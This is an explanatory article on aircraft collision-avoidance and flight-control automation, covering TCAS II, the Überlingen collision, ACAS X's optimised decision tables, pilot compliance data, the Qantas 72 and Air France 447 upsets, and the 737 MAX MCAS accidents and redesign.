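The Beznau crews had time to notice when their software misled them, but pilots of two airliners on a collision course may have only half a minute. Each crew's best move also depends on what the other crew does. To help prevent such collisions, large passenger and cargo aircraft worldwide carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which is conventional automation without machine learning. It issues advice to climb, descend or limit vertical speed, but in its standard form it does not move the controls. International rules require pilots to follow this advice even when an air traffic controller has ordered the opposite.

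### How TCAS II works

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop TCAS in 1981, and Congress made it compulsory after an airliner and a private aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The system works independently of controllers on the ground and serves as a last resort when they fail to keep aircraft apart. The FAA's booklet on version 7.1 describes this sequence:

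1. Interrogation. TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, once a second when they are close. Their transponders, which also answer air traffic control radar, reply. From the replies, TCAS works out each aircraft's distance, direction and, if the transponder reports it, altitude. It cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.
2. Time to closest approach. TCAS divides the distance by the closing speed, and the difference in altitude by the vertical closing speed. Fixed distance limits cover aircraft that drift together too slowly for these times to give a warning.
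3. Traffic advisory. Between 20 and 48 seconds before closest approach, depending on altitude, a voice calls "traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but should not leave their assigned path yet.
4. Resolution advisory. Between 15 and 35 seconds before closest approach, TCAS compares the separation that a climb and a descent would produce. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. It then selects the mildest manoeuvre that meets the target.
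5. Coordination. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the first unit to choose a direction sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite one. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the unit with the higher transponder address switches.
6. Response. The calculation assumes that the pilot starts to manoeuvre within five seconds, with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of gravity, and reaches 1,500 feet a minute. If TCAS later strengthens or reverses the advisory, it allows only 2.5 seconds and assumes a sharper manoeuvre.

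Suppose two aircraft at 15,000 feet are 4 nautical miles apart and closing at 480 knots. The time left is:

4 ÷ 480 × 3,600 = 30 seconds

At this altitude, the limits are 45 seconds for a traffic advisory and 30 seconds for a resolution advisory. The pilots therefore heard "traffic, traffic" 15 seconds ago, when the aircraft were 6 miles apart, and should now hear an instruction to climb or descend.

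A pilot who is flying level and responds to a climb advisory as TCAS assumes will take five seconds to react and about three more to reach 1,500 feet a minute, which is 25 feet a second. By closest approach, the aircraft has gained:

25 × (30 − 5 − 1.55) ≈ 585 feet

The 1.55 seconds allow for the lower vertical speed while the aircraft accelerates. The TCAS target at this altitude is at least 400 feet of separation. Each additional second of delay reduces the separation by 25 feet, so a pilot who takes more than about 12 seconds to react cannot reach the target unless the other aircraft also moves away. Startle can disrupt a pilot's thinking for longer than that, which is one reason TCAS gives a traffic advisory first.

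The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would cut near mid-air collisions by more than 90%, but would also cause a few new ones. TCAS depends on the other aircraft reporting its altitude correctly and on both crews flying roughly as the software assumes.

### Opposite orders over Japan and Germany

On 31 January 2001, near Yaizu, Japan, a controller used the wrong flight numbers while trying to separate two Japan Airlines aircraft. TCAS issued an advisory to climb to the crew of the Boeing 747 and an advisory to descend to the crew of the DC-10. The DC-10 crew followed their advisory, but the 747 crew kept descending as the controller had instructed. Aviation Safety Network estimates that the aircraft were 105 to 165 metres apart horizontally and 20 to 60 metres apart vertically, while Fullbrook (2002) reported that they came within 10 metres of each other. According to *B747/DC10, Japan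 Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, the 747 crew's avoiding action prevented a collision but caused 100 injuries on board.

Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, a similar conflict killed 71 people near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Boeing 757 with two pilots and a cargo was flying north at 36,000 feet. A Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying west at the same height. A single controller in Zurich was handling both, because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that the company had tolerated for years. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigators, reconstructs the last 50 seconds:

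| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller orders a rapid descent to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend". The captain begins to comply about two seconds later | TCAS: "climb". At the same moment, the pilot pushes the nose down |
| 21:34:59 | | The copilot points out the climb advisory. The instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down |
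| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the order, then says the other aircraft is to the right. It is to the left |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew report a TCAS descent to the controller | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "increase climb". The copilot points this out too |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Each aircraft descended about 1,100 feet after the resolution advisories. Either descent would have been enough to avoid the collision if the other aircraft had stayed level. But one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller, who had left the Boeing at its assigned height. The crews would probably have survived if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller.

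The Tupolev crew noticed the TCAS advisory to climb. Five people were in the cockpit, and the copilot, who had no official duty on that flight, pointed it out twice. But the controller had ordered them to descend seven seconds before the advisory, so they had already committed to descending. The instructor, whom the BFU considered the pilot in command, decided to follow the controller's order. The pilot flying hesitated, pulling back briefly on the controls, and pushed forward again after the controller repeated the order.

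The BFU named two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev crew followed his instruction instead of the TCAS advisory. The BFU also found a systemic cause in the rules for TCAS, which it called "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". Any judgement of the crew should take into account that they had two conflicting orders and no clear rule about which came first.

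The software also had a weakness. With both aircraft descending, TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster and the Tupolev to climb harder, which could help only if the Tupolev crew decided to climb after all. Version 7.1 of TCAS can reverse its advisories in more of these "vertical chases", in which one crew flies against the system's instructions. According to the FAA, the change followed the accidents in Japan and Germany.

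### The rule and its exceptions

Japan's investigators published their findings in July 2002, the same month as the German collision. They asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, to give TCAS advice priority over controllers' instructions. The BFU made a similar recommendation three months later, and ICAO amended its rules in November 2003, according to FindZebra's *2001 Japan Airlines Mid-Air Incident*.

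Pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. According to OPSGROUP, an association for flight operations staff, ICAO makes an exception when the aircraft faces a greater danger, such as terrain or a stall. American guidance also allows a crew to decline an advisory if they can definitely see the aircraft that caused it and can keep clear of it themselves, in which case they take responsibility for the separation. Even so, under this guidance pilots should not manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the advisory, because the other aircraft may be going that way.

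The software has its own exceptions. Wind shear and ground proximity warnings silence TCAS voice alerts. TCAS gives no descend advisory below about 1,100 feet above the ground, and no resolution advisory at all below about 1,000. Airlines can also configure it not to issue climb advisories that exceed the aircraft's performance.

Under American rules, once a crew reports a resolution advisory, the controller may not give them a contrary instruction and is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others until it has returned to its assigned altitude or resumed normal separation. These rules work only if the controller knows about the advisory. The Boeing crew reported theirs 23 seconds after it began and 13 seconds before the collision. The instruction to pilots therefore has to work without the controller's help.

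TCAS should take priority over the controller mainly because it coordinates both aircraft. It also updates every second, whereas the Zurich controller needed almost eight seconds to speak his first order. A controller may know more about what the crews intend and about the surrounding traffic, but has no time to discuss it with both crews. If every crew puts TCAS first, each can predict what the other will do, which neither crew can achieve by its own judgement alone.

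### ACAS X: a table of costs

Engineers wrote the logic of TCAS II as a large set of rules and special cases, and revised it as problems appeared. For its successor, ACAS X, they instead specified a model of an encounter and how undesirable each outcome would be, and a computer calculated the best advisory for each situation. The FAA has been developing the airliner version, ACAS Xa, since 2008, according to FlightGlobal.

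The model is a Markov decision process, in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the present state and the action taken. Here the state includes the aircraft's relative position and vertical speeds, and the actions are the possible advisories. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts 16 of these, plus the option of giving none. The calculation, called dynamic programming, uses this recursion:

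Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the total expected cost of giving advisory a in state s, assuming that every later advisory is the one with the lowest expected cost. It is the immediate cost, C(s, a), plus the average of the lowest expected costs from all possible next states, with each state s′ weighted by its probability, P(s′ | s, a).

The designers assign a very large penalty to a collision and much smaller ones to alerts and reversals. The computer then fills in a table, starting at the closest approach, where the outcome is known, and working backwards in time. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) explains that engineers load the finished table onto the aircraft. In flight, the software estimates the current state, looks up the nearby entries and interpolates between them. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025)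 explains that the table allows for uncertainty about what the aircraft and pilots may do next, while the lookup allows for errors in measuring where the aircraft are now.

ACAS X uses a table that was optimised in advance and does not change in flight, so the system does not learn from an aircraft's encounters. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) studies neural networks, a form of machine learning, as a way to store such a table in less space. This research proposal is separate from ACAS X, and such a network would need its own evidence that it reproduces the table safely.

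### The pilot inside the machine

TCAS II assumes that pilots respond after five seconds. ACAS X models the delay with a geometric distribution, so a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding each second. If that chance were 20%, the average delay would be five seconds, but about 11% of pilots would still not have responded after ten (0.8¹⁰). The optimiser therefore ranks advisories that leave some room for delay above those that are safe only if the pilot responds promptly.

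A toy choice shows how much the assumed pilot matters. Suppose the risk of collision is 1% if the system waits and 0.1% if it alerts and the pilot complies. Suppose also that an alert costs as much as a tenth of a percentage point of collision risk, so that the designers treat one collision as equal to 1,000 alerts. If every pilot complies, alerting costs 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, against 1 for waiting. If half of them comply and the rest carry on as before, alerting costs:

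0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.65

The system should still alert pilots, because alerting is better than not alerting whenever more than about 11% of them comply. But it can become the worse choice if even a few pilots respond in the wrong direction.

| Assumed pilots (invented numbers) | Collision risk after an alert | Cost with the alert included | Cost of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comply | 0.10% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
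| Half comply, half do nothing | 0.55% | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Half comply, 40% do nothing, 10% go the wrong way and run a 10% risk | 1.45% | 1.55 | 1.00 |

The real calculation can also include the option of alerting a second later, when the system may have more information about the other aircraft but less time to avoid it. The table is optimal only for the model and penalties that its designers chose. If real pilots behave differently from the pilots in the model, a different table could be safer.

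*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that ACAS X improved on TCAS in simulated encounters, with significantly fewer reversals and fewer altitude crossings. Its designers had promised both less collision risk and fewer unnecessary alerts. Some risk remains because sensors are noisy, pilots take time to respond, and a system that alerted at every slight chance of collision would be unusable. The paper uses machine learning in the testing tool, which searches for likely failures in simulation, and not in the aircraft.

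Regulators now permit ACAS Xa, but international standards do not require it. The American standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018. In 2022, ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* made it an additional way to meet the international requirement. European rules specified TCAS II version 7.1 until 2025, when the European Union followed a proposal in EASA's *Opinion No 03/2024* (2024) and admitted aircraft with ACAS Xa. ACAS Xa can coordinate with TCAS II and gives pilots a familiar display, so the two can share airspace, and an airline with working TCAS II units has no regulatory reason to replace them.

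### How often pilots comply

Pilots rarely receive a resolution advisory. *What's Going On Up There?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020) reports one for every 6,567 flight hours in a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. The captain of the Boeing at Überlingen had flown 851 hours in the 12 months before the collision. At the reported rate, a pilot who flew that much every year would receive an advisory about every eight years.

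The same researchers later measured compliance in two ways. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, examined 1,176 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. Method A checks whether the aircraft has reached the required vertical speed. Method B gives credit for the time a pilot needs to react and for the limited acceleration that TCAS assumes. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* summarises the results:

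| | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed, method A | 38% | 55% |
| Followed, method B | 55% | 54% |
| Opposite direction, method A | 34% | 17% |
| Opposite direction, method B | 1% | 1% |

OPSGROUP repeated the figure of 34% as the share of aircraft that manoeuvred in the wrong direction, but that is probably far too high. If an aircraft is descending at 1,500 feet a minute when its pilot receives a climb advisory, and the pilot responds exactly as TCAS assumes, the aircraft is still descending slightly eight seconds later. Method A can count this correct response as opposite. Radar delays further complicate the comparison, because an advisory may begin up to four seconds before the radar records it, so some pilots had more time to respond than the study measured.

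Method B's result is more believable, but it still shows poor compliance. Few pilots go the wrong way, though almost half respond too weakly, too late or not at all. Airline pilots generally did better than cargo, military and business pilots. When pilots followed the advisory correctly, the aircraft passed with more vertical separation.

In an American study, *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) applied an easier test to 80,955 encounters from 2008 to 2016 in which the first advisory was to climb or descend. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 feet a minute in the right direction within 15 seconds, and found that only 56% complied. Compliance rates from different studies are hard to compare, but even by this generous definition, a large share of pilots did not do what the rule requires.

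### Why pilots deviate

The European study did not investigate reasons, but in the American data, compliance depended largely on what the pilots were doing when the advisory came. Pilots followed 69% of descend advisories and 58% of climb advisories when they were not on parallel approaches, in which two aircraft descend side by side towards neighbouring runways. They were less likely to comply if they had to reverse their current climb or descent. On parallel approaches, they followed only 7% of advisories that required a reversal. Nearly all of the required reversals were from descent to climb, so complying would usually have meant abandoning the landing. The crew could often see the other aircraft and knew why it was there.

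Many advisories are also unnecessary. Londner and Moss cite an earlier American analysis in which 51% of advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. In Europe, about two-thirds of advisories tell pilots to level off, typically because they are climbing or descending fast towards an assigned height just above or below another aircraft's. TCAS has no information that they intend to stop there. A pilot who has seen several unnecessary advisories may reasonably doubt the next one, but has five seconds to decide whether it is necessary.

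Some deviations come from the wording of the advice. Version 7.0 used "adjust vertical speed, adjust", which always meant the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent, but several pilots increased it instead. Version 7.1 uses "level off, level off", which sometimes requires a larger change than necessary but is much harder to misunderstand. Designers had already changed the first advisory in some encounters because pilots ignored most first advisories that required them to reverse direction. In both cases they accepted a less exact manoeuvre because pilots were more likely to fly it.

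This trade can change which advice is best. Suppose a climb would leave a collision risk of 0.1% if the pilot follows it, a descent would leave 0.2%, and ignoring either would leave 1%. With perfect compliance, the climb is better. With the American compliance rates, the expected risks are:

Climb: 0.58 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 1 = 0.48%

Descend: 0.69 × 0.2 + 0.31 × 1 = 0.45%

The descent is now slightly safer, although it is the worse manoeuvre. Londner and Moss therefore argue that designers should use a detailed model of pilots. In almost four million simulated encounters, they found that TCAS looked safer under a single average compliance rate than under a model that varied the rate with the situation. Pilots were less likely to comply in the encounters where compliance would have helped most.

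That finding calls for some caution because the compliance rates came mostly from encounters that were never dangerous. Pilots who ignore an alert about an aircraft they can see might react differently to an alert about one they cannot see. The radar records also leave out what controllers said, so the study cannot show how often pilots still face the choice the Tupolev crew faced.

### When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

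The FAA's booklet tells pilots to disconnect the autopilot and fly a resolution advisory by hand, but on some newer aircraft the autopilot can fly the advisory. *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine *Safety First*, describes two functions. One flies the advisory if the autopilot is on, or shows the pilots how to fly it if the autopilot is off. The other reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace by making the aircraft approach its assigned altitude more gently.

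The second function moves the pilots from in the loop to on the loop. They can still disconnect the autopilot, so they have more control than with automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes over when a pilot has not acted. But if they are startled or busy, the aircraft now manoeuvres instead of continuing towards the other one. In the earlier example, removing the five-second delay would raise the height gained from about 585 feet to 710. The aircraft would also respond just as promptly to a wrong advisory, such as one caused by a false altitude report, and the crew would have only seconds to recognise the error.

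*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) compared several ways of improving compliance. On average, pilots complied for 96.6% of an advisory's duration, but they complied from beginning to end in only 68% of runs. A training programme improved compliance, while changing the traffic display made no significant difference. An automatic response increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced the time in compliance during crossing climbs, in which the aircraft must climb through the other aircraft's altitude. Airlines that use automatic responses therefore still need to train pilots for manoeuvres that seem to take them towards the other aircraft.

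## Flight control software that limits or opposes the pilot

Pilots can disconnect an autopilot that is flying a collision avoidance manoeuvre. Some flight control software gives them less freedom because it is designed to prevent certain pilot mistakes. Flight envelope protection resists or blocks inputs that would take the aircraft outside safe limits of speed, pitch, bank or structural load. It does not use machine learning, and neither did the Boeing software behind the two 737 MAX accidents.

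The most important limit in these cases is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A larger angle produces more lift up to a point, beyond which the smooth airflow breaks down and the wing stalls. Sensors on the sides of the fuselage measure the angle.

### Hard limits and soft limits

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. On an Airbus in normal operation, a pilot can pull the sidestick all the way back and the aircraft will not stall, because the computers hold the angle of attack just below the angle at which the wing would stall. They also cap the bank angle and the load on the structure. The pilot cannot exceed these hard limits by pushing or pulling harder.

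Boeing's fly-by-wire aircraft, the 777 and 787, have soft limits, which a pilot can exceed by applying enough force. If a 777 pilot banks too steeply, the control wheel pushes back towards level. As the aircraft slows towards a stall, the pilot has to pull harder to keep the nose up.

The case for hard limits is that a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead needs all the available lift at once. The pilot can pull fully back without feeling for the edge of the stall, which is difficult for a frightened person. The case for soft limits is that designers cannot foresee every emergency. A pilot may need to overstress the wings to avoid hitting the ground, or to overrule the computer when they know a sensor is wrong. Exceeding a soft limit takes extra force, so pilots are unlikely to do it by accident.

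Pilots probably pull too hard by mistake more often than they have a good reason to exceed a limit, which favours limits they cannot override. But this holds only if the computer correctly calculates how close the aircraft is to the limit.

### Qantas flight 72: protection against a stall that was not happening

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. One of the three units that supply flight data to the control computers began sending brief false values, or spikes. *In-flight upset* (ATSB, 2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, explains how the spikes got past the software's checks.

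For most measurements, the computers used the median of three values, so one bad value had little effect. They treated the angle of attack differently because two of its three sensors were close together on the right side of the fuselage. If the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. The computers therefore averaged sensor 1, on the left, and sensor 2, on the right, with these safeguards:

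- If either value strayed too far from the median of all three, the computers used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- If a value stayed wrong for more than one second, they rejected that data unit for the rest of the flight.
- When the 1.2 seconds were over, they accepted the next average without comparing it with the median.

A spike shorter than one second was therefore harmless unless another was present 1.2 seconds after the first one began. On flight 72 this happened. The true angle was about 2.3 degrees and the spike was 50.6, so the computers used:

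(50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2 ≈ 26 degrees

The computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall. The stall protection moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise and lower the nose, by 4 degrees. A second function, which counters a tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 degrees. The captain pulled back immediately, but his sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch for about 1.8 seconds. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, throwing almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously. Less than three minutes later, the computers commanded a second, milder dive.

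Each of the aircraft's flight control computers had two channels that checked each other, with software written by different teams, and other computers took over after the first dive. This redundancy did not prevent the second dive, because all the software followed the same flawed specification.

This was the only case the ATSB found in 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft. Certification rules allowed that rate, about 4 per 100 million hours, for a failure with "hazardous" effects. Airbus redesigned the calculation. A soft limit might have let the captain's pull take effect sooner, but it would hardly have prevented the injuries, because a person needs much of those 1.8 seconds to react.

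### Air France flight 447: protection withdrawn

On flight 72, the computers kept protecting the aircraft based on false data. Flight control computers can also withdraw a protection when their data conflict. This happened on 1 June 2009 on an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. At 2:10:05 UTC the autopilot disconnected, and the computers switched from "normal law" to "alternate law". The sidestick still controlled pitch in much the same way, but the computers no longer prevented the aircraft from stalling.

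The captain was resting. The two copilots recognised that they had lost their speed readings, and one called out the change to alternate law. The pilot flying raised the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed to about 38,000 feet. The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying may have believed that the aircraft could not stall, which would have been true in normal law.

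The stall warning also stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, the readings became valid and the warning sounded again, so the right action appeared to cause the alarm. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

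Withdrawing the protection was reasonable, because the software could not determine the aircraft's speed. But pilots then had to fly by hand at high altitude without one of their usual safeguards, while trying to work out what had failed. The French investigators found that the cockpit's failure messages had not helped the crew connect the problem with the right procedure. The US National Transportation Safety Board cited that finding seven years later in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, its September 2019 report on the 737 MAX.

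### Why Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX

The 737 is an older design without the full fly-by-wire controls of the 777. For the MAX, Boeing fitted engines with larger fans in redesigned housings, which tended to push the nose up further when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing made aerodynamic changes and added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

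MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Its angle sets the trim, the balance at which the aircraft flies without the pilot pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS acted only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack was above a threshold. It then trimmed the nose down, and reversed the movement once the angle of attack had fallen. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

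Boeing first designed MCAS for fairly fast flight. In March 2016 it decided to revise the system to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The air exerts less force on the tail at low speed, so the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect, and the largest movement in one activation grew from about 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a simulator and left its classification unchanged.

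Pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the trim switches on the control wheel, which in principle gave them more authority than the Qantas captain had. But if the sensor still showed a high angle, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches, so the limit on each activation did not limit the total movement. In a hypothetical example, if each activation moved the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees and the pilot reversed only 2, the aircraft would be 2.5 degrees out of trim after five rounds, the equivalent of one full activation left uncorrected.

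### The pilots Boeing assumed

Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, counter it with the normal controls and immediately use trim to remove any heavy force on the control column. It also assumed that they would follow a memorised emergency procedure if the movement continued. These assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used them for all its models. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* adds that the guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond within three seconds.

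Boeing's classification of the failure, which rested on an optimistic assumption about pilots, made a single sensor look acceptable. Certification rules require failures to be rarer as their effects become more serious. Boeing's classification, "major", required the failure to be "remote", which on the European scale that ATSB describes means between once in 100,000 and once in 10 million flight hours. A catastrophic failure must be rarer than once in a billion flight hours, and American guidance adds that no single failure should cause one. A sensor that gives a falsely high reading once in a million hours would be reliable enough as the only input to a system whose failure is "major", but a thousand times too unreliable if the failure is catastrophic.

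Boeing used a simulator to test how pilots would react to an MCAS activation, but the test left out most of the effects of a real sensor failure. The simulator moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose dropping. A false angle-of-attack reading would also have set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. Boeing also did not examine repeated activations.

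Airline pilots knew even less than the test pilots. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* describes MCAS as largely unknown before the first accident. Boeing expected crews to recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the existing procedure, which was to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and automatic throttle, set two cutout switches to cut off the electric trim, and trim by hand. But Boeing's reasoning was about a stabiliser that moved continuously, whereas MCAS stopped when a pilot used the trim switches and started again five seconds later.

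### Three flights with a false reading

The first crew to face the failure, on a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018, survived it. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the captain's stick shaker ran from take-off until the end of the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly trimmed the nose down and the pilots countered it, until the captain set the switches to cutout. He switched the trim back on, but the problem returned almost immediately, so he cut it off again and the crew finished the flight with manual trim.

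He told an engineer about the speed and altitude alerts and a warning light. But the aircraft's log did not mention the continuous stick shaker or the runaway stabiliser procedure, according to the Indonesian findings reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. The next crew therefore did not know which action had worked.

That crew flew Lion Air 610 from Jakarta on 29 October 2018. The same sensor again read about 20 degrees too high, and the stick shaker and alerts came on as before. The first officer had to ask air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and five seconds later MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps, which stopped MCAS from operating, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes MCAS acted more than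 20 times. The crew countered it each time, but only partly the last few times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

On 7 November the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, adding the symptoms of a false angle-of-attack reading and an instruction to use the cutout switches and leave them in the cutout position for the rest of the flight. Regulators required airlines to pass this information on to pilots but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week.

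Ethiopian Airlines 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. Shortly after lift-off, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees above the right. The events then followed in this order:

1. After the flaps retracted, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds later the captain trimmed back, but only part of the way.
2. Five seconds after he stopped, MCAS acted again. He countered this movement fully, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.
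3. The pilots discussed the cutout switches and used them. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up.
4. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief nose-up trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the electric trim back on.
5. Five seconds later MCAS trimmed the nose down again, and the aircraft dived into the ground. All 157 people on board died.

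With the switches in cutout, the crew could trim only with a hand wheel, which can be very hard to turn when an aircraft is flying fast and far out of trim. That may be why they restored the electric trim, contrary to the new instructions. Electric trim was the quickest way to relieve the force on the column.

### What the NTSB concluded in 2019

None of the three crews immediately carried out the runaway stabiliser procedure when MCAS first acted. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for the effect of many simultaneous alerts. Its report examined the certification process rather than the pilots' actions, because the FAA was still using that process for other aircraft.

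The National Transportation Safety Board's seven recommendations covered more than MCAS. Where manufacturers assume that pilots will respond to a failure immediately and correctly, the board wanted them to consider every alert the failure could set off, and to change the design, procedures or training if pilots might respond differently. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design.

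TCAS also relies on a model of how pilots respond, and researchers can use radar data to check how often pilots comply with its advisories. False activations of MCAS were too rare to check its model this way, so a realistic simulator test was the best chance of finding the mistake in the model before the aircraft entered service.

### Design, maintenance and crews

Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors for Lion Air 610, and Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarises their conclusion as a chain of events that began with Boeing but needed other failures too. The faults fall into four groups:

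- Design: MCAS depended on one sensor and could act repeatedly.
- Certification: Boeing's classification rested on assumptions about pilots that proved wrong, and the FAA had approved those assumptions.
- Maintenance: the sensor was miscalibrated and nobody detected it. The incomplete log then hid the seriousness of the previous flight's problem.
- Crew response: the pilots did not manage the alerts, the repeated activations and the radio calls effectively. The investigators attributed this partly to the difficulty of the situation, but also to weaknesses in manual flying, procedures and communication that had already appeared in training.

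Investigators disagreed more sharply about the Ethiopian accident. Ethiopian investigators blamed the MCAS inputs. AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report* says the NTSB agreed that these were part of the cause but thought that inadequate crew management and the airline's insufficient preparation also contributed. The NTSB held that the crew could have recovered by following the procedures available at the time. Key.Aero reports that the French investigation bureau also questioned the Ethiopian findings.

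The NTSB and the Ethiopian investigators also disagreed about facts. The NTSB attributed the false reading to an object, most likely a bird, that knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that the final report omitted its evidence for this. If the NTSB is right, poor maintenance had no part in starting the second accident. The NTSB also called the Ethiopian finding about missing MCAS documentation misleading, because Boeing had informed all operators four months before the crash. AirlineRatings' *US NTSB Criticizes Ethiopian MAX report* lists another NTSB objection, that the Ethiopian draft wrongly assumed the speed and altitude alerts had not appeared and judged the crew on that basis.

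The NTSB's view that the crew could have recovered is compatible with its criticism of Boeing's assumptions. The earlier Lion Air crew showed that recovery was possible, but it was the only one of the three crews to save its aircraft. A design has to allow for what pilots are likely to do as well as what they could do. Written instructions were also a weak substitute for simulator practice, especially for an emergency that began with a false stall warning close to the ground.

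### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX after the second accident, and the FAA lifted its grounding order in November 2020. Most of the required changes addressed something that went wrong on the accident flights.

| Change | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and is disabled if they differ too much | One false sensor was enough to trigger MCAS |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high | MCAS acted more than 20 times on Lion Air 610 |
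| MCAS cannot move the stabiliser so far that the pilot is unable to counter it with the column alone | Repeated trim left the crews unable to hold the nose up |
| An alert that the angle-of-attack sensors disagree works on every aircraft | Crews saw the consequences of the bad sensor but not the cause |
| Pilots have revised procedures and train in a simulator | Pilots had little or no preparation for a false activation |
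| Operators test the sensors before an aircraft returns to service | A miscalibrated sensor went undetected at Lion Air |

FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room* also lists new routing for the stabiliser's trim wires to meet a wire-separation standard. This corrected a weakness that played no part in either accident. A separate advisory board found the new MCAS design safe, subject to further work that Boeing and the FAA later completed, according to FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). The European regulator carried out its own design review.

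The sensor comparison would probably have prevented both accidents, because the readings disagreed long before the crews retracted the flaps. The pilots would still have had a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed readings, so the new alert and the training remain important even with MCAS disabled.

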